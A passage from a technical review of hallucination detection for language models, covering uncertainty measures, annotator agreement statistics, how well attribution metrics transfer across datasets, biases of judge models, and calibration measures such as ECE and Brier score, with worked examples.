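Clarifying a question and asking it again can help show why a model's answers disagree. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) had a second model read the conflicting answers and decide whether the question was ambiguous or the first model lacked knowledge. Clarification greatly reduced the uncertainty in the cases the second model had labelled ambiguous, but had little effect where knowledge was missing. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that knowing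 whether a question is ambiguous helps predict errors, although its method needs training questions with ambiguity labels.

### Later tests

Many reported gains in this field depended on word-overlap labels. *The Illusion of Progress* replaced these with labels from GPT-4o mini and found that semantic entropy retained more of its performance than most methods. Its average AUROC fell from 0.782 to 0.712 for Mistral and rose slightly, from 0.751 to 0.760, for Llama 3.1 8B. EigenScore, which compares the model's internal representations of its repeated answers, fell from 0.817 to 0.656 for Mistral and from 0.763 to 0.686 for Llama.

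The paper's headline figure is a drop of up to 45.9%, for perplexity on the Google queries. This overstates the fall because it is a percentage of the lower score. The drop is 31% of the original score.

The average length of the sampled answers detected errors almost as well as more elaborate measures, because wrong answers tended to be longer. With five example answers in the prompt, average length had an AUROC of 0.721 for Llama and 0.713 for Mistral, compared with 0.773 and 0.732 for semantic entropy. Sampling methods may therefore be partly detecting length, and a new method should at least have to outperform average length. Word-overlap labels remained in use. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025), published two months later, counts an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score is at least 0.5.

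In a broader test, *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) compared 46 measures of uncertainty on four tasks. Most were useful for short factual questions. On RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked the parts of responses that the context didn't support, each type of measure performed close to guessing on average. The rankings of the measures on any two tasks also had little in common, so a measure that does well on trivia may do badly on summaries.

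The weak results on RAGTruth make sense, because a model can depart from its context without being uncertain. In the earlier example of the outdated European Union page, a model that ignored the page and answered "27" from memory every time would have a semantic entropy of 0, even though none of its answers would adhere to the context.

Agnimo and colleagues also found that sampling more answers is not always worth the extra computation. The probability the model gave its original response, which requires no further answers, was among the best measures on average, although its rank varied between tasks. All three models in the test date from 2023, because RAGTruth has human labels only for a fixed set of older responses. The results are therefore better evidence of the methods' general weaknesses than of their accuracy on current models.

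### Asking the model how sure it is

Asking the model whether its answer is right takes less computation. In Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), a model proposes an answer and then judges whether it is true. The score, P(True), is the probability it gives to "true". The results were encouraging across a range of tasks, and improved when the model could see several of its own answers before judging one. The researchers also trained models to predict, before proposing an answer, the probability that they would answer correctly, called P(IK) for "I know". This ability carried over only partly to new kinds of task. Farquhar and colleagues helped P(True) by including up to 20 solved examples in the prompt, but its average AUROC was 0.698, well below that of semantic entropy. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so the gap may be smaller for today's models.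 If a model's probabilities aren't available, one can ask it to state its confidence as a number, as Pesaranghader and Li (2026) suggest in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*. With either method, a model that assigns high probability to a false answer can also report high confidence in it.

### Answers that change between days

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading public chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and annotated the repeated answers to 22 of the questions. It found clear failures of consistency in only "a handful of cases", including one model that abandoned a coherent answer altogether. Chatbots also sometimes presented outdated information as current. Comparing repeated answers would not reveal this error if a chatbot gave the same outdated figure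 every day.

Answers collected on different days can also differ for reasons that do not apply to ten answers collected at once. In an earlier trial, Full Fact identified 39 major errors in five months. Some chatbots corrected themselves days later, often citing Full Fact's articles, which suggests that their answers changed because of new evidence rather than guessing. Others kept repeating the error. Comparing different chatbots would not always have helped either, because most of those asked about an AI-generated picture of a Ryanair cabin window said it was real.

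## How well the metrics match human labels, and whether this carries over to new data

Every kind of metric described so far has matched human labels well in at least one test. A developer who wants to use one has different documents and questions, and often a newer model, and needs to know whether the result will still hold. That depends on the metric and on how reliable the labels in the original test were.

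### How often people agree

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) contains 17,790 responses from six models. The models answered everyday questions from three retrieved passages, summarised news articles, and described restaurants and bars using data from the review site Yelp. Two people independently marked the hallucinated words in each response, and a third reviewed the cases where they differed considerably. The first two agreed on whether a response contained a hallucination for 91.8% of responses, but they agreed on only 78.8% of the spans they marked.

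Some of this agreement is luck. About 43% of the responses in RAGTruth are hallucinated, and two people who each flagged 43% at random would still agree on 51% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For whole responses in RAGTruth, kappa is roughly (0.918 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or 0.83. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. These two values mean the same for Krippendorff's alpha, which also works for three or more annotators.

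*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) is a deliberately harder dataset, built from articles on whose summaries five popular detectors had often disagreed. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, labelled summaries by ten models. Agreement between annotators (alpha) was 0.75 for summaries that were either consistent with the article or clearly bad, and 0.58 once the "questionable" category was included. Both figures were measured after the annotators had discussed their disagreements. In the first round, when they worked alone, alpha was as low as 0.

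*AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) takes 1,610 test claims and their cited evidence from four older datasets and keeps the original labels. Half of the claims are labelled as supported and half as unsupported. One of the datasets comes from *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), a study of AI search engines in which pairs of annotators agreed 82% of the time on whether a citation supported its statement.

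Comparing such figures across datasets is risky because they depend on how varied the responses are. In *The Coverage Illusion* (2026), three annotators rated 100 responses from a working RAG system for faithfulness on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating was 4.78 and alpha was 0.01. The annotators hardly disagreed, but nearly every response got the top mark, so chance alone would have produced almost the same agreement.

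### What divides annotators

Much of the difficulty in matching human labels comes from claims that are true but missing from the context. If a response says that a restaurant takes credit cards and the data doesn't mention cards, RAGTruth counts this as a hallucination but marks it as possibly true. FaithBench has a "benign" category for unsupported additions that a reader would accept. For some models, the hallucination rate depends heavily on whether such additions count. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an unwanted hallucination in 49% of its FaithBench summaries, but the figure rises to 84% with benign and questionable hallucinations included.

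Some of the Yelp records have no value for fields such as outdoor seating, and models often reported the missing value as a "no". RAGTruth also counts this as a hallucination and again marks it separately, so that users of the dataset can decide whether to count it.

Annotators may also have had more information than the metric is given. Li and colleagues examined 321 errors that GPT-3.5 made on AttributionBench and attributed 66% to the model overlooking or misreading details. Another 26.8% arose because the annotators could read the whole web page while the model got only an extract. In some of these cases, the label looked wrong when judged against the extract alone.

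One of the researchers' examples shows how hard it can be to tell whether a label is correct. Annotators accepted the claim that Ireland last qualified for the World Cup in 2002, but the researchers say nobody could accept it from the extract alone. According to the extract, by 2026 Ireland will not have played in the finals since a campaign "24 years earlier". Since 2026 minus 24 is 2002, the annotators were arguably right.

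Clearer instructions help annotators agree. *MEMERAG* (2025), a multilingual RAG benchmark, started with a long list of error types and got very low agreement. A shorter list raised agreement to only 0.45 on Gwet's AC1, another chance-corrected measure. Agreement reached 0.81 after *MEMERAG* added a "challenging to determine" option and a flow chart that every annotator had to follow. The option probably accounts for part of this increase because it gave annotators a label for doubtful cases, which makes the labels more consistent without making those cases any clearer.

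*Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) estimates that 9.1% of 1,749 fact-checking examples were ambiguous and 6.7% had the wrong label. Some were ambiguous because the checker needed a fact that the document didn't state, such as that H₂O is water, and others because the verdict depended on rounding. Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous examples changed the ranking of the tested models.

### Errors that annotators share

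Two careful annotators can agree and both be wrong, most easily when they overlook the same thing. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when other researchers rechecked 408 RAGTruth responses, the number of marked hallucinations rose from 86 to 865. Yu, Zhang and colleagues then rechecked 2,675 responses themselves and found 1.68 times as many hallucinated responses as the original labels showed. Part of the increase may come from a stricter standard, and because the paper also presents a new detector, its labels may favor the kinds of errors that detector is built to find. Even so, the original 91.8% agreement evidently included many responses in which both annotators had missed an error. A detector that finds such an error is penalized for a false alarm.

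People also seem to forgive a small error in a good summary. By the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested whether human labels follow this strict rule. They had five models judge each sentence separately, then scored each summary both by the strict rule and by averaging the sentence verdicts. If one sentence in three is unsupported, the strict rule gives the summary 0 and the average gives it 0.67. On two of four benchmarks, the average matched the human labels better than the strict rule for all five models. On the other two, it did so for three of the five.

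The researchers then looked at summaries labeled "faithful" even though all five models had flagged at least one sentence. A person checked 78 of the flagged sentences against the articles and confirmed that 61 were unfaithful. Of the two clearest benchmarks, AggreFact-Other, a mixed set of summaries, is better evidence than HaluEval, because HaluEval's labels mostly record how each example was made rather than how readers judged it.

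This bias in the labels could favor RAGAS over ChainPoll, even if ChainPoll applied the definition more accurately. RAGAS averages over claims, so it is lenient in the same way as the annotators, while ChainPoll's judge is supposed to fail a response for a single unsupported claim.

As detectors improve, faulty labels account for more of their apparent mistakes. *DeepFact* (2026) examined 36 cases in which its fact-checking system contradicted a benchmark, and judged that 32 probably reflected problems with the label. The researchers were assessing their own system, so the true number may be lower.

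### Eight scorers on four datasets

Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026), in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, asked whether a scorer that works well on one dataset of claims and evidence also works well on the next. They tested eight:

- **Word overlap** is the number of different words that the claim and the evidence share, divided by the number of different words in the two together.
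- **Three embedding scores** measure how close the two texts are in meaning. Two use different embedding models, MiniLM and MPNet, and the third blends MiniLM's score with word overlap.
- **BERTScore** matches individual words in the two texts by the similarity of their embeddings.
- **Two NLI models** estimate whether the evidence entails the claim. One learned from MNLI, a general collection of sentence pairs, and the other also from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset.
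- **MiniCheck** is the small checker trained to combine evidence from several sentences.

The data were the 1,610 claims in AttributionBench. AttributedQA contributed 230 short claims, Stanford-GenSearch 600 statements from AI search engines, ExpertQA 612 claims from answers to specialists' questions, and LFQA 168 claims from long answers. As an outside check, the researchers added 2,150 items from HAGRID, another dataset of long answers with human labels. The table gives the AUROC for six of the eight scorers.

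| Dataset | Word overlap | MPNet | BERTScore | MNLI model | FEVER model | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA | 0.634 | 0.766 | 0.692 | **0.904** | 0.897 | 0.884 |
| LFQA | 0.802 | 0.771 | **0.909** | 0.531 | 0.720 | 0.852 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 0.818 | 0.779 | **0.838** | 0.822 | 0.765 | 0.783 |
| ExpertQA | 0.539 | **0.618** | 0.569 | 0.565 | 0.608 | 0.577 |
| HAGRID | 0.752 | 0.750 | 0.793 | **0.800** | 0.787 | 0.791 |

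The MNLI model is the best scorer on AttributedQA but is close to guessing on LFQA, while BERTScore rises from 0.69 on AttributedQA to 0.91 on LFQA. Kendall's tau, which ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for exactly reversed ones, is −0.64 between the two datasets. Of the 28 possible pairs among the eight scorers, 23 switch order from one dataset to the other. If one dataset were simply harder, every scorer would do worse on it, but their order would not reverse.

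None of the eight scorers was portable, which the researchers defined as staying within the 95% confidence interval of the best scorer on all four AttributionBench datasets.

### Choosing a metric by its record elsewhere

A developer without labels might look up several published tests and take the metric with the best average. Ding and colleagues simulated this by hiding one dataset at a time, choosing the scorer with the highest average AUROC on the other three, and measuring how far it fell short of the best scorer on the hidden one. Working through their AUROCs gives these four cases:

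| Hidden dataset | Scorer chosen | Its AUROC | Best AUROC | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA | BERTScore | 0.692 | 0.904 | 0.212 |
| LFQA | MNLI model | 0.531 | 0.909 | 0.378 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | MiniCheck | 0.783 | 0.838 | 0.055 |
| ExpertQA | MiniCheck | 0.577 | 0.618 | 0.041 |

The average loss is 0.172. Using the MNLI model on every dataset would have given a smaller average loss, about 0.11, even though its performance collapses on LFQA. A more cautious rule, which picks the scorer with the smallest worst loss on the visible datasets, leads to the same four choices.

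MiniCheck would have been the best single scorer to keep, with an average loss of 0.044. We know this only after seeing the results on all four datasets, but a second test also favoured MiniCheck. On eight more datasets with 7,336 labelled pairs, it came first on four and had an average loss of 0.015. Four scorers came first at least once, and the MNLI model's scores ranged from 0.494 to 0.946. MiniCheck's developers assembled the benchmark that contains these eight datasets, which may have helped it.

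The researchers advise developers to have people label a sample of their own data and compare candidate scorers on it. LFQA's 168 claims were enough to show that BERTScore beat the MNLI model, with a 95% interval for the difference of 0.24 to 0.50, but not to separate BERTScore from MiniCheck, whose AUROCs differ by 0.06. A sample of that size will reveal a scorer whose performance has collapsed, but it may not show which of two good scorers is better.

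### What the audit leaves open

Long evidence could explain part of the collapse, but not all of it. NLI models have trouble with long passages, and evidence in LFQA averages 321 words and 14 sentences, compared with 103 words and four sentences in AttributedQA. But the MNLI model did no better when the researchers doubled the amount of text it could read, and on evidence of similar length (89 to 180 words), it scored 0.934 on AttributedQA and 0.597 on ExpertQA. It was also the best scorer on HAGRID, where the claims are about as long as in LFQA, which suggests that claim length isn't the cause. HAGRID's evidence consists of short quotations, so that result doesn't rule out an effect of long evidence.

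The failure is also specific to one trained model, not entailment models in general. On LFQA, the FEVER model reached 0.720 and MiniCheck reached 0.852. A claim that "NLI" works or doesn't work is therefore of little use to a developer who doesn't know which model the test used.

No scorer got above 0.62 on ExpertQA. The claims may be hard to check, or the labels may be poor, for example if annotators relied on pages or expertise that the scorers lacked. The audit's results are consistent with either explanation.

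It also doesn't test whether a metric ranks whole systems correctly. A metric that scores many single claims wrongly can still put two chatbots in the right order if its errors are equally frequent, and in the same direction, for both. Metrics may not meet this condition. *Verify with Caution* (2025) found that they misestimated the accuracy of whole systems inconsistently, though it compared only a few systems.

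### A strong judge model as the answer

Ding and colleagues tested a strong judge model, which many developers would say solves the problem and makes small scorers outdated. Claude Opus 4.8 gave each claim a support score from 0 to 1. They used 120 claims per dataset, but 72 of the 480 got no usable score. The third column below counts those as 0.5.

| Dataset | Judge | Judge, missing scores as 0.5 | MiniCheck | Best of the eight |
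|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA | 0.918 | 0.892 | 0.884 | 0.904 |
| LFQA | 0.878 | 0.859 | 0.852 | 0.909 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 0.794 | 0.763 | 0.783 | 0.838 |
| ExpertQA | 0.731 | 0.708 | 0.577 | 0.618 |

The judge did not do very badly on any dataset, which matters a lot when no labels are available. The last column is also a harsh comparison, since it uses the best scorer for each dataset, picked after seeing the results. Compared with MiniCheck alone, the judge scores much higher on ExpertQA and about the same elsewhere once we include the missing scores. The comparison is rough because the small scorers were tested on all the claims and the judge on a sample.

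The judge cost about 100 times as much, and its scores can change from run to run. The researchers also cut the evidence to 1,500 characters (about 250 words), less than the average for LFQA, which may have put the judge at a disadvantage.

The way a judge model is prompted can matter as much as the choice of model. On FaithBench, Bao and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of a detector's accuracy on hallucinated summaries and its accuracy on clean ones. None of 12 detectors scored above 58%, and GPT-4o scored 56%, where guessing gives 50%. The summaries came from articles on which the detectors had disagreed, which partly explains the low scores. Seven months later, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reported 79.5% for GPT-4o with a prompting method called FaithJudge, and 84.0% for OpenAI's o3-mini.

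### Agreement between judges is not accuracy

Agreement between two strong judges from different companies does not prove that their verdict is correct. In the same audit, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 labelled 160 AttributionBench claims and agreed with each other (kappa 0.83) much more than with the human labels (kappa about 0.47).

Because the labels here are split evenly, these figures mean that the two judges agree with each other on roughly 92% of claims and with people on roughly 73%. Both judges therefore contradicted the human label on about 22% of the claims. If they disagreed with the human labels independently of each other, this would happen on about 7%.

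One possible reason is that the judges share a bias, such as reading "according to the evidence" more strictly than people do. *LEMON* (2026) reports this kind of bias in a Qwen model that labelled new responses under RAGTruth's rules. The model rarely missed a hallucination and mostly erred by flagging too much. Two judges with the same bias will agree with each other on the cases where they are wrong.

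The human labels may instead be wrong. On Stanford-GenSearch, the judges agreed with each other most closely, with a kappa of 0.90, but their agreement with people was low. AttributionBench had already noted in its error analysis that annotators could consult the full web page, whereas the judges saw only extracts. Testing this explanation would require new annotators to label the same extracts. Until then, neither the low kappa with people nor the high kappa between judges shows whether the judges are right.

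Agreement with people also varied by dataset. Claude matched 93% of the human labels on AttributedQA and 58% on ExpertQA, so a single validation result can be misleading. Friel and colleagues found that GPT-4's labels for RAGBench matched human judgement on 93% of examples from one component dataset, DelucionQA, but this is weak evidence of how well the labels match human judgement in the medical, legal and financial parts of the collection. GPT-4's labels in RealHall have the same limitation.

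A second case concerns how researchers calculate agreement. In *RECOM*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) had five small models answer questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit. Three judge models then rated each answer from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for faithfulness, here meaning how well it reflected forum users' replies. Alpha was 0.898 for relevance and 0.853 for faithfulness, both reliable by the usual standard.

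But the researchers made half of the 10,000 rated items by pairing answers with the wrong question. The judges gave these an average relevance of about 1.2, against 4.1 to 4.6 for the real pairs. Mismatches such as a tip about Pop-Tarts in reply to a question about waking up are easy to spot, so the three judges' agreement on them will produce a high alpha even if they differ on the real answers.

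A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose two judges reject all 100 mismatched answers, and each accepts a random 80 of the 100 real ones. They agree on 68% of the real answers, which is the rate expected by chance, so kappa is 0. Over all 200 answers they agree on 84%, and the rate expected by chance is 52%, so kappa is 0.67.

Krishnappa and colleagues pooled the two groups because alpha can be low when nearly all ratings fall in a narrow range, even if the raters hardly differ, as happened in *The Coverage Illusion*. Both ways of calculating alpha therefore have drawbacks, and a reader needs both figures and the spread of the ratings. The study has no human ratings, so we can't tell from its alphas whether the judges were right. The judges may also share a preference for long answers, since their relevance ratings put the five models in order of answer length. Such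 a preference would raise agreement without making the ratings more accurate.

Levy and colleagues found that agreement on single comparisons does not guarantee agreement on rankings. Two model annotators compared pairs of answers from 12 versions of a RAG system and reached a kappa of 0.79. The ranking based on their choices had a correlation of −0.36 with the ranking based on RAGAS scores. Both methods separated the broad tiers, so the rankings differed in the order within them.

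### Judges and their own family

A judge model may also score text from its own model family too highly. In *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 was the best judge of answers from the New Bing search engine, with about 85% accuracy, but the paper cautions against optimism because New Bing itself ran on GPT-4. Reviewing earlier work in *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) note that a judge's own style and training data can skew its verdicts. In Mohammadi's pilot, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated its own answers more highly than Claude Sonnet 5.5 did. This is consistent with such a bias, but the pilot can't show whether Haiku favoured its own answers or was lenient in general.

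None of this shows how large the effect is for context adherence. A judge may give its own model family higher scores because that family's responses are better, so a fair test would use only responses that people have labelled as hallucinated. If a judge accepts 30% of those from its own family and 10% of those from others, it is probably favouring its own, unless its family's errors are harder to spot. RAGTruth would suit this test because it contains responses from six models to the same inputs, though those models date from 2023.

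The problem is harder to isolate for factual correctness, because a judge may accept an error that it would also make, rather than because it favors the style. As a precaution, *RECOM* used three judges from developers with no connection to the five models under test. This is easy and sensible, but it doesn't rule out errors that the judges and the tested models have in common.

### Planted and natural errors

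Human labels are expensive, so many tests use planted errors. Researchers know the label because they swapped in an answer from another question or told a model to hallucinate. In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) asked whether success at detecting planted errors predicts success at detecting real ones.

The detector combined three scores: the similarity of the response's embedding to the documents, an NLI model's estimate of how well the documents support the response, and the share of the response's words with no close match in the documents. Sinha set the threshold on each dataset to catch about 95% of the hallucinations, then counted the false alarms.

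| Dataset | Source of the errors | Hallucinations caught | Clean responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT, mostly told to hallucinate | 94.5% | 100% |
| RAGTruth | Six models' ordinary responses | 94.5% | 87.7% |
| WikiBio | GPT-3's ordinary biographies | 96.5% | 50% |

The result for RAGTruth is only slightly better than chance, since a detector that flagged 95% of outputs at random would have a false positive rate of 95%. The same method separated the swapped answers perfectly. The figure for WikiBio is uncertain because 92% of the dataset's 238 passages contain hallucinations, which leaves about 19 without any.

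Sinha concludes that embeddings can't detect real hallucinations and that a judge model can. Results on RAGTruth support the first claim well, but the evidence for the second is much weaker. Sinha reports a 7% false positive rate for "GPT-4", but the model was the smaller GPT-4o mini, and it caught only 67% of the hallucinations. It was still clearly better than embeddings, which flagged about 78% of the clean responses when the threshold was set to catch the same share of hallucinations. However, Sinha tested the judge only on HaluEval and describes the errors in that dataset as real.

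*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) classifies HaluEval as a dataset of prompted errors, which matches how ChatGPT produced most of them. Its question-answering part also has the length flaw that Friel and Sanyal found. Flagging the longer answers works well, so the judge's result is less impressive. *The Semantic Illusion* thus shows that success on crude swaps doesn't carry over to subtler errors, planted or natural, but it offers no evidence that a judge handles natural errors well.

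In a cleaner comparison, Chen and colleagues trained a detector on labelled examples. Its F1 score was 99.6% on HaluEval but only 66% to 69% on two datasets of natural errors, RAGTruth and their own TRIVIA+. The share of hallucinated examples, which is half in HaluEval and about a third in the other two, can explain very little of this drop. F1 depends on that share, but a detector that makes so few errors on HaluEval would lose less than one point if the share fell from half to a third.

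The TRIVIA+ sample is also skewed, because the researchers kept only questions on which one model's answer shared almost no words with the reference answer. They did this to find more hallucinations for their annotators, but it leaves out errors that look nearly right, such as "23 episodes" for "24 episodes".

A detector can take shortcuts on natural errors too. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) warns that in RAGTruth the type of task may reveal the label. The published counts support this, since models hallucinated in 69% of the business descriptions and in about 30% of the answers and summaries. A detector that flagged only the business descriptions, and all of them, would flag 56% of the hallucinated responses and 19% of the clean ones, for an AUROC of 0.68, without comparing any claim with its source. A detector could also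 use writing style to tell which model wrote a response, since 66% of Mistral's responses contain hallucinations, compared with 14% of GPT-4's. Calculating the AUROC separately for each task and each model removes both shortcuts.

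## When a score can be read as a probability of hallucination

In the methodology for its Hallucination Index, a ranking of language models, Galileo writes that the lower a Correctness score is, "the higher the probability of hallucination". An older Galileo guide goes further and says that a low score indicates "a high probability for hallucination". But in the first footnote of the ChainPoll paper, Friel and Sanyal assume only that the scores are in the right order, not that they are probabilities.

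The Index's wording is compatible with the footnote because it only compares responses with one another. The guide's wording is a claim about how high the probability is, which doesn't follow from how the responses rank. If hallucinations are rare, the responses with the worst scores can be the most likely in the set to contain one, even though most of them don't.

### Four quantities behind one number

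In this section, as in the ChainPoll paper, a higher score means a more suspect response. If four of five votes flag a response, its score is 0.8. This score is the share of votes that flagged the response, and it is easy to confuse with three other numbers.

One probability is the judge's chance of flagging this response, meaning the share of its votes that would be flags if we could ask it about the response endlessly. Five votes give only a rough estimate of that chance. A judge with an 80% chance of flagging a response will produce five flags 33% of the time, four flags 41% of the time, three flags 20% of the time, and fewer than three 6% of the time.

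The probability that a response is hallucinated differs from the chance that a judge will flag it. A particular response either contains a hallucination or doesn't, so the probability describes what we know about the response, as Valentin, Fu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs*. In practice, it means the share of responses with the same score that turn out to be hallucinated. Collecting more votes from the judge brings the share that flag the response closer to the judge's chance of flagging it, but not necessarily closer to the probability of hallucination. If the judge consistently relies on a false claim, it may flag a true response every time.

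Claim-based metrics estimate the share of false claims in a response. That share can be small even when the response certainly contains a hallucination.

Galileo's *Enhancing AI Accuracy* says the Correctness score uses "probabilistic modeling", but calculates it as the ratio of "yes" judgements to all judgements. To convert this ratio into a probability of hallucination, we also need to know how often the judge is wrong and how common hallucinations are.

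### What one flag means

The detector from the first section flags 80% of hallucinated responses and 10% of clean ones. About 67% of its flags were correct when 20% of responses were hallucinated, but only 20% were correct when 3% of responses were hallucinated.

We can get the same results from odds, which make it easier to add further votes. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p). Bayes' rule gives the odds after a flag:

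odds after the flag = odds before × (share of hallucinated responses flagged / share of clean responses flagged)

The ratio in brackets is 0.8/0.1, so each flag multiplies the odds by 8. At a base rate of 20%, the odds rise from 1:4 to 2:1, which is a probability of 67%. At a base rate of 3%, they rise from 3:97 to 24:97, or about 20%.

The same calculation applies to published accuracy figures. Galileo reports that GPT-4.1, used as the Context Adherence judge on an internal set of RAG responses, found 89% of the non-adherent responses and wrongly flagged about 10% of the adherent ones. Its flags were right 90% of the time, which implies that about half the responses in the set were non-adherent. If only 3% of a company's responses are non-adherent and the judge's error rates stay the same, its flags will be right about 22% of the time.

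### What five flags mean

The votes are independent given the truth if, once we know whether a response is hallucinated, seeing one vote doesn't help us predict the next. In that case, each flag multiplies the odds of hallucination by 8, and each "clean" vote multiplies them by 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. The table gives the resulting probabilities.

| Votes that flag the response | Score | Base rate 3% | Base rate 20% |
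|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 1.0 | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.8 | 96.6% | 99.6% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.6 | 43.9% | 86.3% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.4 | 2.1% | 14.9% |
| 1 of 5 | 0.2 | 0.1% | 0.5% |

Even in this ideal case, the score differs from the probability of hallucination. A score of 0.6 corresponds to a 44% probability at one base rate and 86% at the other, and a score of 0.4 corresponds to much less than 40% at both.

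At the other extreme, the judge gives the same answer every time, so five flags provide no more evidence than one. At a base rate of 3%, the probability of hallucination after five flags is still 20%, not the 99.9% it would be if the votes were independent.

Repeated votes from one model with one prompt fall between these extremes, because averaging them reduces the effect of the model's occasional mistakes but not its consistent ones.

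Suppose a judge flags 80% of hallucinated responses and 10% of clean ones on average, but 5% of clean responses contain a true claim that it always marks as false. It flags the other clean responses about 5% of the time. Among hallucinated responses, it flags 60% every time and the rest half the time. If the judge checks each of 1,000 responses five times and 3% are hallucinated, about 18 hallucinated and 49 clean responses will be flagged all five times, so a response with five flags has a 27% probability of being hallucinated. Running the judge a hundred times would leave that probability at 27%, because the clean responses still flagged every time are the ones it always gets wrong.

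### How dependent the votes are

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured this kind of dependence between different judge models. Nine models from seven families labeled 1,000 sentence pairs by whether one sentence entailed the other, contradicted it or did neither, a task close to checking context adherence. The right answer for each pair was the majority label from 100 human annotators.

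Kohli recorded which pairs each model got wrong and calculated the average correlation r between the models' errors. The formula for the effective number of votes, for k judges, is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Nine judges provide fewer independent votes the more correlated they are, from nine votes with no correlation down to one with perfect correlation. The average correlation was 0.39, which left about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine judges gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time, whereas a unanimous answer from nine independent judges of similar accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Some of the answers marked wrong may be reasonable readings of ambiguous pairs, since Kohli deliberately included pairs on which people disagreed. But shared difficulty, measured by how much the annotators disagreed, explained only a small part of the gap.

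These were different models, each asked once, and repeated votes from one model are probably more alike. *SynthAVE* (2026), a system for labelling product data for online shops, used 21 combinations of judge model and prompt. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. If ChainPoll's five votes had a correlation of 0.53, they would carry as much information as about 1.6 independent votes. The true figure could be lower, because ChainPoll also uses the same prompt for every vote.

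The effective number of votes measures how much averaging reduces random error. We can't use it in Bayes' rule by multiplying the odds by 8^1.6, because a few responses that always mislead the judge can matter more than the average correlation. We can instead estimate the probability directly by labeling responses and calculating the fraction at each score that are hallucinated.

### Measuring calibration

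A score is calibrated if a fraction s of the responses that receive a score of s are hallucinated. Researchers check this with a reliability diagram, in which they group responses into bins by score and plot the fraction hallucinated in each bin against the bin's average score. The points of a calibrated detector lie on the diagonal. Points below it show that the scores overstate the risk of hallucination.

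Here is an example with 100 labelled responses and three different scores:

| Score | Responses | Hallucinated | Observed rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 12 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 1.0 | 20 | 16 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of responses in each bin:

ECE = Σ (responses in bin / all responses) × |observed rate − average score|

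In the example, ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.15. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) calls ECE the most common measure of calibration in deep learning.

A detector can have a low ECE without being useful. In the example, 33% of responses are hallucinated. A program that gave every response a score of 0.33 would have an ECE of 0, even though its scores would not distinguish hallucinated responses from the rest.

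The Brier score penalises this. It is the average of (score − truth)², where truth is 1 for a hallucinated response and 0 for a clean one, so lower is better. The detector in the example has a Brier score of 0.174, and the constant program has 0.221. Replacing the detector's three scores with the observed rates of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8 lowers its Brier score on these responses to 0.149, but its AUROC stays the same because the order hasn't changed.

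A second version of ECE, which Pesaranghader and Li use as their definition, compares the detector's confidence in its verdict with its accuracy. A hallucination probability of 0.1 then counts as 90% confidence in the verdict "clean". This version can hide errors that run in opposite directions. Suppose a detector is 90% confident in 50 flags, of which 40 are right, and 90% confident in 50 "clean" verdicts, all of which are right. It is right 90% of the time overall, so the ECE is 0, even though only 80% of its flags are right.

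### Good calibration with poor ranking

Cherif compared AUROC and ECE for six detection methods on 600 responses from four small models (1.5 to 3 billion parameters). The methods ranked differently on the two measures.

| Method | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Model rates its own claims | 0.688 | 0.390 |
| Agreement between repeated answers | 0.638 | 0.372 |
| NLI model | 0.584 | 0.368 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.527 | 0.083 |
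| Judge model | 0.510 | 0.392 |
| Search, then NLI model | 0.454 | 0.510 |

Semantic entropy had by far the best calibration but ranked responses little better than chance. The method based on agreement between repeated answers was second best at ranking, but its hallucination scores between 0.05 and 0.20 would have greatly understated the risk if read as probabilities, because the observed hallucination rates in that range were between 39% and 69%.

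The low ECE for semantic entropy is weaker evidence of calibration than it appears. Cherif reversed the scores of the last three methods in the table, replacing s with 1 − s, after seeing that they tended to be higher for correct responses. This changes calibration, because a score of 0.9 becomes 0.1, although Cherif says it has no effect. A developer without labels would not have known to reverse the scores.

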